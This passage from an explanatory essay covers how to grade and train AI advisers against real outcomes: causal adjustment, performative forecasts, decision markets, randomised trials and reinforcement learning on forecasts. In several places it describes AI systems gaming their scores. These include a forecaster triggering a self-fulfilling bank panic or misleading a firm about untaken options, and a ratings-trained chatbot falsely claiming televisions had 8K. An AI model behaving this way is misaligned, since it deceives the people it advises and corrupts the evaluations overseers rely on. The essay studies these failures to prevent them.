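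Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer by weighting each patient by 1 divided by the share of equally ill patients who made the same choice. Four in five severe patients followed the advice, so each of those followers counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. Only one in five mild patients followed it, so each of those followers counts as 1/0.2 = 5. Weighted this way, the followers represent all 2,000 patients and have 400 × 1.25 + 180 × 5 = 1,400 recoveries, or 70 per cent. For patients who did not follow the advice, the weights are 5 for severe cases and 1.25 for mild ones, which gives 80 × 5 + 640 × 1.25 = 1,200 recoveries, or 60 per cent.

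With dozens of recorded factors, the two methods can give different answers, because adjustment depends on a good model of who recovers and weighting depends on a good model of who follows advice. Weighting also makes it obvious when there is too little data. If only two of the 1,000 mild patients had followed the advice, each would count 500 times, and whether one of them recovered would change the overall estimate by 25 points.

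Graders should adjust only for facts from before the advice. If an AI system recommends a drug that works by lowering fever, a grader who compares patients with the same temperature three days later will remove the drug's benefit from the comparison. A dated record of what the adviser knew helps graders avoid this mistake.

### A confounder nobody recorded

Both methods fail if the confounder is missing from the record. If nobody had recorded severity, the grader would know only that half of all patients followed the advice, so each patient would count twice and the rates would still be 58 and 72 per cent.

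Recording severity may not be enough either. Suppose the advice is useless, but some severe patients have a relative at home who looks after them. Whether or not they follow the advice, 60 per cent of those with this help recover, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. Relatives also encourage patients to follow the advice, so 600 of the 800 severe patients who follow it have help at home, compared with 100 of the 200 who don't. The followers then have 600 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.2 = 400 recoveries and the others have 100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2 = 80, exactly as in the table. The figures for mild patients could arise in the same way, so the table fits useless advice as well as it fits advice that adds 10 points. Collecting the same information on more patients wouldn't help the grader tell which is true.

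Part of this problem is easier when the adviser is an AI. A doctor's recommendation may depend on something the file doesn't mention, such as how ill the patient looks, but a chatbot's recommendation depends only on the text and images it receives, which the grader can save. Many models also generate text partly at random. If the grader reruns one patient's file 20 times and the model recommends surgery 14 times and waiting 6 times, the original recommendation was in effect a random draw with about a 70% chance of surgery. Across many such files, the grader can use those probabilities to weight the outcomes and compare the two recommendations without having to measure other differences between patients, such as whether they have relatives at home.

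This comparison measures the effect of receiving a recommendation, whether or not the patient followed it. It requires a model that sometimes gives different answers to the same file, and it is unreliable if users keep asking until they get the answer they want.

### Defendants whom judges keep in jail

Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether a defendant would return for trial, but can find out only by releasing the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges release the people they consider safe, partly based on things that aren't in the files, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

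Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 135 of them fail to return to court. An AI system ranks those 900 by risk, and the grader counts the 200 riskiest as jailed. If 65 of these failed to return, 70 failures remain among the other 700 defendants, or 10 per cent. A stricter judge with similar cases released 700 of 1,000, and 98 of them, or 14 per cent, failed to return. At the same release rate, the AI system's choices would have led to fewer failures. The grader doesn't need to guess missing outcomes, because the lenient judge released everyone the AI system would release.

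The method requires the two judges to have comparable defendants, which is plausible if the court assigns cases by rota. It also can't test the AI system on the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. The system might have released some of them, so the 10 per cent reflects the lenient judge's decisions as well as the system's. And a judge may care more about violence than about missed court dates, in which case a better forecast of missed dates would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

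Advice can determine which outcomes become visible. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period when bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent. Albright argues that this is because a recommendation shields judges from blame if a defendant they release is later arrested for violence. If harsh recommendations also sway judges, an AI system that recommends jail whenever it is in doubt will rarely be proved wrong, because no one can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

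A lender can estimate how refused applicants would have repaid by approving a random 2 per cent of those its AI system would refuse and counting each of them 50 times. It will make a few bad loans as a result. A court can't reasonably release dangerous defendants at random, so it has to rely on differences in how readily judges release defendants.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A bail forecast affects whether anyone sees the outcome, but other forecasts change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought people would invalidate any authoritative economic forecast by acting on it. A forecast of a traffic jam can likewise prove wrong because drivers avoid the road.

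Later scholars showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for people's reaction to the forecast, as long as a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Suppose a road will jam with probability 0.9 − 0.6*q* if the published forecast is *q*. For the forecast to match the actual probability, *q* must equal 0.9 − 0.6*q*, so *q* = 0.9/1.6, or about 56 per cent.

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for such cases and studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that it has influenced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as two repeating steps, in which the developer fits the model and then its deployment shifts the data. On the example road, a first forecast of 90 per cent leads to jams on 36 per cent of days. If the forecaster then publishes 36 per cent, jams occur on 68 per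 cent of days. Publishing each new result as the next forecast gives 49 per cent, then 61, and the forecasts eventually settle at 56. If drivers reacted much more strongly, the swings between forecasts would grow.

An accurate forecast can be less useful than an inaccurate one. On this road, announcing a 56 per cent chance of a jam leads to jams on 56 per cent of days, while announcing 90 per cent leads to jams on only 36 per cent. Scoring would still favour the first forecast, because its expected Brier score is 0.25 against 0.52 for the second, and lower is better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how predictions influence the data, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

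Self-fulfilling forecasts are a worse problem, because more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if a respected AI system forecasts 10 per cent, but a 99 per cent chance if the system forecasts 99 per cent and depositors panic. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the system scores better if it starts the panic, which matters a great deal if developers reward a model for its scores.

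When a forecast can influence the outcome, the grader should record who saw it and when. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the forecast as one of the causes of the outcome, alongside the facts of the case. To estimate the forecast's influence, the grader needs similar cases that received different forecasts or none. For example, if a road authority publishes its traffic forecast only on randomly chosen days, the unpublished forecasts can be scored directly against the traffic that followed, since drivers never saw them. The difference in jams between days with and without a published forecast shows the effect of publishing.

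### Accurate clinical models that harm patients

Doctors act on forecasts too, and this can make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

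With some illustrative numbers, the result looks like this.

| Policy | Fast-growing tumour: survive six months | Slow-growing tumour: survive six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone (before the model) | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours (after) | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.70 |

The AUC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that ranks patients at random scores 0.5. The AUC of the hospital's model has risen because using it killed 20 more of the patients it predicted would die. A reviewer who looked only at the AUC would recommend keeping the model.

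A model can also score badly because acting on its predictions helped patients. Suppose a hospital that has never given a preventive drug starts giving it to patients whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug cuts their risk from 30 to 10 per cent, the same as everyone else's, the model's ratings no longer predict who will have a heart attack, and its AUC falls to 0.5. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might withdraw it for poor performance.

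A loss of calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is good. The radiotherapy model predicted 50 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours and the hospital observed 30 per cent, while the heart model predicted 30 per cent risk and the hospital observed 10 per cent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it was not useful for deciding on treatment. Either the doctors treated everyone as before, or they changed treatment only where doing so did not affect the outcome.

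The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but in the simulations harm occurred without extreme treatment effects. A hospital can compare survival for each kind of patient before and after it adopts a model, though other things may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that gives some randomly chosen doctors access to the model and others no access.

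### Paying for forecasts about options nobody takes

An adviser that forecasts the result of each option has a different way to influence its score. In the heat-pump memo, for example, the grader could score only the forecast for the option that the firm took. Suppose an AI system thinks that a firm has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a profit target if it enters a market and a 5 per cent chance if it stays out. The system's expected Brier score is 0.25 if the firm enters and about 0.05 if it doesn't. The system can improve its score by persuading the firm to stay out with a false forecast that entry would almost certainly fail. The resolver will then void that forecast because the firm didn't enter.

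The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets that forecast the result of each option, so that a decision-maker can pick the best. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that experts can profit from lying in these markets, because forecasts for rejected options are never scored. For example, a manager is choosing between two developers. The market forecast gives A a 60 per cent chance of finishing a project on time and B 80 per cent, and experts earn money by improving the forecast for whoever gets the job. One expert believes that the right figures are 70 and 80. If the expert reports both, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's figure was already right. If the expert instead raises A's figure to 70 and lowers B's to 65, the manager hires A. The expert is then paid for correcting A's figure and loses nothing for lying about B, because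 B never does the project.

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the manager choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the choice that led to it. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and pays for reductions in expected Brier score. Correcting A's figure reduces the expected score by (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, and lowering B's to 65 per cent increases it by (0.8 − 0.65)² = 0.0225.

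- If the expert is honest, the manager hires A 10 per cent of the time and pays 0.01/0.1, so the expected payment is 0.01.
- If the expert lies, the manager hires A 90 per cent of the time and pays 0.01/0.9, for an expected 0.01. But the manager hires B 10 per cent of the time and charges 0.0225/0.1, for an expected loss of 0.0225. The total is −0.0125.

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by changing the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that every option needs some chance of being chosen, because an expert can say anything about an option the manager will never take. If an option has a 1 per cent chance, the manager has to multiply its score by 100, and the largest possible payout grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

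Random choice also means sometimes taking an option that looks worse. In the example, the manager gives up one percentage point of on-time delivery on average (10 per cent of the gap between 80 and 70). *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast, for every option, something that can be observed whether or not that option is taken. This avoids the random choice but depends on finding a good proxy. In a later paper, Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can often get an honest recommendation from a single expert without randomising. The simplest way is to pay the expert a fixed share of the profit. The expert then wants the firm to take the best option, but has no particular reason to be honest about the others.

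Even honest conditional forecasts may not measure the effect of a choice, because they too can be confounded. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a forum essay, points out that they give the probability of a result if we *see* the decision, which can differ from its probability if we *make* the decision. If forecasters expect the heat-pump maker to enter only after receiving large private orders, their forecast of profit "if the firm enters" will include the good news about those orders.

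The essay argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads and refund bets on the other coin. A trader should be willing to pay more for a bet on B, the worse coin, because other traders may discover which kind it is. If they find that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the bet will be refunded.

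Hanson replied that the most profitable estimate will win in the market and is the one to use for decisions. Another commenter argued that the distortion applies only while an option looks unlikely to be chosen, because a trader whose own bid gets the option chosen can no longer count on a refund. That seems right, and it means that the highest price may be more trustworthy than the others. Choosing at random solves the problem more fully, because a random choice reveals nothing about what the managers know.

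### Randomised trials of AI advice

A randomised trial applies the same idea to advisers. If chance decides who gets the AI system's advice, the two groups should be similar in severity, help at home and everything nobody thought to record. The trial has to compare everyone offered the advice with everyone not offered it, because comparing only those who followed it would bring the confounding back.

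Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran such a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). The trial lasted from May to November 2023, and half of the owners could consult an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4 over WhatsApp, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Eighty per cent had never used generative AI.

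The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15 per cent better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out. This explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers did not assign the suggestions at random. Still, an average near zero can hide both harm and benefit, and a grader who read only the advice would also have missed the harm.

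If an advised shop in a business trial takes customers from a nearby shop in the comparison group, the difference between the groups includes both the first shop's gain and the second shop's loss. The trial therefore overstates the benefit of giving every shop the adviser.

The most informative medical evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. An AI tool there called AI Consult checks the notes of clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a quality-improvement study in the network, covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool.

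Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better when officers had the tool. They randomly assigned 52 officers to have access to the GPT-4o-based tool and 51 to work without it. The 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls this one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves results for patients, not just clinicians' performance.

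| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Experts judged the diagnosis appropriate | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Experts judged the treatment plan appropriate | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The reviewers clearly preferred the work of officers who had the tool, but the trial did not show that their patients did better. In the first row, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, yet the odds ratio is below 1, which favours the tool. The adjustment for clinic and officer probably explains this. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers, not patients, and by chance the groups were very uneven at some clinics. At one, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did. Differences between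 clinics could therefore distort the raw comparison, as severity did in the table of 2,000 patients. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment, with an interval that is compatible with no effect, is weak evidence.

The trial also does not show that the reviewers were mistaken. Suppose the tool reduced treatment failures by 16 per cent, the same proportion as the reduction in diagnostic errors. The failure rate would fall from 2.0 to 1.68 per cent. A trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, even if patients who saw the same officer were no more alike than other patients. This trial had under 5,000, and its interval is compatible with both a reduction of that size and no reduction.

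There are other reasons why better ratings might not lead to better results. Most primary-care patients recover whatever the officer does, and 98 per cent of these patients had no treatment failure. The reviewers judged written notes, and a tool that improves the notes may improve the care less. In a much smaller group of feverish patients, the trial found no detectable difference in correct antibiotic use. The officers also ignored much of the advice. Of 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, experts considered 92 per cent safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 19.5 per cent. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treatments such as those for high blood pressure.

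Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing measures than treatment failure, but they are rare. Fourteen patients had such an event in the group with the tool, and 17 did in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

Two randomised trials from 2026 tested medical chatbots, one in primary care and one on referrals to specialists. But not every new trial measures later outcomes. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which members of the public did no better with AI than with other methods, such as an internet search. Participants responded to ten medical scenarios written for the study, so the trial tested their decisions but couldn't show what happened to any patient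 afterwards.

### When a trial is unethical or too slow

Doctors generally consider a trial ethical only if they don't already know which option is better for the patients in it. If an AI system warns that two drugs may be fatal together, and the warning is well founded, nobody should withhold it from a random half of patients. A trial is easier to justify when the options look almost equally good. Suppose the system estimates that one drug has a 71 per cent chance of working and another 70. By that estimate, choosing between them at random lowers patients' chance of success by half a percentage point on average, and it gives the grader a fair comparison of the two drugs.

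If everyone must have access to an adviser, a grader can instead randomise a reminder to use it. Suppose the reminder raises the share of patients who follow the advice from 30 to 50 per cent, and recovery rises from 60 to 62 per cent. If the reminder affects recovery only by getting people to follow the advice, the 2-point gain comes from the 20 per cent whose behaviour it changed, so the advice raised their recovery rate by 2/0.20 = 10 points. A hospital that can't install a system everywhere at once can also draw lots for which wards get it first. If randomising isn't possible, the grader has to look for an accident that had a similar effect, as when the bail recommendations reached judges in only some cases.

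The other obstacle is that newer models may be available by the time a trial is published. The AI Consult trial enrolled its patients in twelve weeks, but the journal didn't accept the paper until June 2026, over a year after the first patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" because newer models may do better. Results from a trial of ten-year outcomes would be much more out of date. It would be more useful to test a model that a hospital will keep for years, or to randomise access to whichever version is current and so measure the value of an up-to-date adviser.

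A trial can't grade a decision that someone makes only once. The heat-pump maker will either enter the neighbouring market in 2027 or stay out, and nobody can observe the profit it would have made from the other choice. A company selling the AI system could still randomise access among its next 2,000 business customers and compare the profits of those with and without it. The heat-pump maker would then know what the advice is worth to an average customer, but would still have to work out whether it is more like the Kenyan owners who gained or the ones who lost.

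## Training models on outcomes that arrive late

A developer can use outcomes to improve an adviser as well as to grade it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. It has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Forecasts are harder to learn from because checking one may take months and even a good forecast can get a bad score.

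### How one outcome changes the model

The training loop has five steps.

1. Freeze the information. The developer gives the model a question and only the material available on a chosen date.
2. Sample several forecasts. The model answers the same question, say, four times, reasoning afresh each time.
3. Get the outcome, either by waiting for it or by using a question that has already resolved.
4. Score each forecast.
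5. Update the model, so that reasoning that led to above-average scores becomes more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts to forecast whether a regulator will approve a drug, and gives probabilities of 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. The reward for each attempt is its negative Brier score, so higher is better. The update depends on how far each reward is above or below the average of the four.

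| Forecast | If the drug wins approval | If it doesn't | Average, if 70% of such drugs win approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

One approval pushes the model towards forecasting 90 per cent and one rejection pushes it towards 60, so any single outcome moves it slightly in the wrong direction. Over many similar drugs, though, the 70 per cent forecast is reinforced most on average, as it should be under a proper scoring rule.

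Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for users of the company's training service, runs this loop on old prediction-market questions. It trains on 1,024 questions about events that closed before 20 October 2025, with 32 forecasts per question, and tests on 256 questions about events that first appeared on or after that date. After 128 updates, Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.171, and GLM-5.3's improved from 0.205 to 0.153. Always forecasting the overall frequency from the training questions would have scored 0.229.

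Qwen's score improved to 0.174 after 64 updates, worsened to 0.193 after 96, and then improved again. A developer who had stopped at 96 updates would have seen only a quarter of the final gain, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of how much this kind of training helps.

### What waiting costs a learner

A model that has to keep learning from current events can't avoid the wait by using old questions. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how much delay can increase a learner's regret, which is the reward it misses compared with always using the best single strategy in hindsight.

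Suppose an adviser serves 10,000 clients one after another and learns each client's result only after advising 99 more. How much harm this delay does depends on whether conditions stay the same.

If each option's chance of success never changes, old results are as informative as new ones, and the delay hurts the learner only through the choices it makes before results arrive. If there are two options and the worse one averages 0.1 points less per client, the delay adds at most about 10 points of regret (99 clients × 0.1 points).

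The guarantee is much weaker if the best option can change at any time, in whatever way is worst for the learner. The method that Joulani and colleagues analyse runs 100 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy has its last result before it gets its next client. But each copy learns from only 100 clients. If regret grows with the square root of the number of clients, a single learner with immediate feedback would have a regret of √10,000 = 100 points, while the 100 copies would have √100 = 10 points each, or 1,000 in total, which is ten times as much.

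These figures are upper limits. Joulani and colleagues believe that delay does add to regret in the first case and multiply it in the second, but they could point to matching lower limits only where the learner also sees how the options it rejected would have done. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extends the analysis to tasks with several steps. If the learner also sees the results of rejected options, the limit grows with √(*K* + *D*), where *K* is the number of cases and *D* is the sum of all the delays. In the example that is √(10,000 + 990,000) = 1,000, again ten times the figure without delay. If the learner sees only the results of its own choices and losses can change arbitrarily, the limit grows with (*K* + *D*) to the power ⅔. That is 10,000, as large as the number of clients, so it guarantees almost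 nothing.

Real advice falls between the two cases. The effect of a blood-pressure drug changes little from year to year, so a medical adviser can learn a lot from old results. A strategy that worked in 2024 may fail in 2027 because competitors have copied it, so delay should hurt a business adviser more.

The reassuring result for a stable world also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. If failures take longer to appear than successes, the learner will act on early results that overstate the success rate.

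These theorems leave out a further difficulty with language models. The update in step 5 works best if the forecasts came from the current model or one close to it. After a year's wait, other training may have changed the model so much that reinforcing last year's reasoning does little good.

### A small model trained on old market questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that this kind of training can make a small model competitive with a much larger one. Their model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which they thought was probably 10 to 100 times fewer than OpenAI's o1. They trained it on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software from sources such as news articles. They gave it headlines from before each forecast date and used each question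 only once, in chronological order, because a second pass would have taught it the answers.

They then tested it on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between forecast and frequency, without squaring.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
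| Polymarket's price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The lead over o1 is less certain, because the 0.190 score comes from combining seven forecasts per question, and a version trained with a different algorithm scored 0.192, which was not significantly better than o1.

The trained model's forecasts might still have contained information that the market price didn't. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on every question, assuming a cost of one cent per trade. The model made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all of the model's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 per cent, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. On questions priced near 0 or 100 per cent, it did no better than chance against the market.

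### Why dividing by the spread taught overconfidence

The same model became far too confident when trained with the standard version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm. For example, it gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Turtel and colleagues then removed one division from the algorithm, which cut the share of forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale from 39.3 per cent to 7.9 per cent.

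GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, as in the drug example, and then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, but it also hides how much worse a confident mistake is than a cautious one. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and in two attempts the model forecasts 90 and 100 per cent.

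| | Event happens (90%) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Brier reward for saying 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Reward after normalising, 90% | −1 | +1 | −0.8 |
| Reward after normalising, 100% | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

If an event happens nine times in ten, forecasting 100 per cent instead of 90 lowers the raw reward by 0.01 on average, because the forecast gains 0.01 each time the event happens and loses 0.19 when it doesn't. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts, normalising the rewards keeps only the sign of their difference. Every win then counts the same, and the overconfident forecast wins nine comparisons in ten.

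Larger groups don't solve the problem. If the model's four attempts are 85, 90, 95 and 100 per cent, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.009 when the event happens and 0.103 when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence about twelvefold relative to the gain. The average normalised reward is +0.76 for the 100 per cent forecast and −0.08 for the correct forecast of 90 per cent.

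Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced the fault to this division. In their first experiment, they trained a minimal model to forecast 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden success rate, and used the log score as the reward. With standard GRPO, the model came to forecast 99 per cent, the highest value allowed, for every category with a rate above one half, and 1 per cent for the others. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. An error of about 0.24 is expected if the hidden rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, because events forecast at 99 per cent would then happen about 75 per cent of the time.

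Both versions of the model matched the actual outcome 75 per cent of the time, if a forecast above 50 per cent counts as a yes and one below it as a no. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore have missed the fault. Bereket and Leskovec also found similar accuracy but very different calibration when they trained a language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was 67 and 68 per cent respectively.

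Developers have started leaving out the division. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a forecasting agent trained without it, shows that besides causing overconfidence, normalising can flatten a forecast or shift probability from one possible answer to another, depending on how the rewards vary.

### Later systems, and the one that waited

Turtel and colleagues used only questions that had resolved before training began, so they didn't have to wait for outcomes. Most later systems also used questions that had already resolved.

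In *Future-as-Label*, published in January 2026, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a method they call Foresight Learning. The training used 5,120 questions that a language model had written from dated news, and the reward was the log score. On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model from the same family seven times its size scored 0.211.

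Much of that gain may be better calibration. Before training, the average gap between the model's forecasts and the observed frequencies was 0.2175. The average squared gap, which is the calibration part of the Brier score, must be at least the square of that, or 0.047. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency would therefore have achieved roughly 70 per cent of the 0.068 improvement without reinforcement learning. This somewhat overstates what the correction could achieve in practice, because it uses the frequencies from the test itself. Training is still useful to a client who wants forecasts that need no correction, but the headline figure may exaggerate how much it improved the model's knowledge of events.

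*Curating the Future*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers open questions, such as who will become a country's prime minister. Its developers generated about 52,000 questions from 250,000 news articles. Training on the unfiltered questions made models worse, because many questions contained clues that gave away the answer, and the models learned to look for them. After training on the filtered questions, OpenForecaster matched much larger models at forecasting events from May to August 2025.

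OpenForecaster's developers also had to change the reward. For open questions, their version of the Brier score gave zero to any answer stated with no confidence, rewarded confident correct answers and penalised confident wrong ones. When trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on 40 per cent of questions. Adding a separate reward for correct answers encouraged the model to keep guessing on hard questions.

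Only FutureWorld, a training system from April 2026, actually waited for outcomes to arrive. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily cycle that begins at 20:00, when the system takes 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will peak at 84–85°F. A model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, adds the rewards to the stored forecasts and updates the model.

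Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days, then had each day's version forecast the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. This is good evidence that a model can learn from outcomes that didn't exist when it made its forecasts, but it only covers a lag of one day, and eight rounds of training with a one-year lag would take eight years.

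Even with a lag of one day, the system could not find answers to 35.65 per cent of questions at the scheduled time over a five-day period, and it discarded all of those questions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful evidence, since many of the answers may have appeared later. Their models could also find prediction-market prices while searching, so they may have partly learned to look up other people's forecasts.

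Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues also trained a model to do its own searching, but on old questions. Their study, *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), used 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and filtered the search results to keep out later information. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. They report that it beat every leading model they tested.

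A lead of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be luck. Both models did slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. The test also gave 0.25 for any question a model declined, so a model that declined every question would have beaten both. The market scored 0.189 on the same questions. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues had excluded any that the market priced below 10 or above 90 per cent. On the 104 questions where the market was least certain, the trained model's lead over Claude grew to 0.007, but its score was 0.274, even further behind a constant 50 per cent.

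The more believable result is the comparison with the same model before training. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79 per cent to nearly all. It also made 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as better discipline. But the filters often rejected pages the model requested, so it may instead have learned that searching rarely helps, which would be a bad habit on the open web. Only live training can rule this out.

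### Hindsight from a simulator

These systems learned to forecast, but people mostly ask chatbots for advice. Companies often train chatbots on ratings people give right after reading an answer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this can teach a chatbot to mislead. People who have just read advice can rate only how well they expect it to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating the good points and leaving out the bad ones.

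Liang and colleagues propose showing the rater what happened before asking for a rating. Since waiting for real results would be slow and could harm people, a language model simulates the client's decision and its consequences. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They argue that it works even if the chatbot's own model of the world supplies the consequences. That model may be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the client, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

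Liang and colleagues' main test was an online shop with three products in each category. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the client had to ask about them. A client scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed. A client who got the feature scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while clients' true scores fell below zero. In one case, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. This chatbot told the client that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

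They then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A company that watched only customer satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The result is convincing within the experiment, but the participants were choosing imaginary products to meet requirements set by the researchers.

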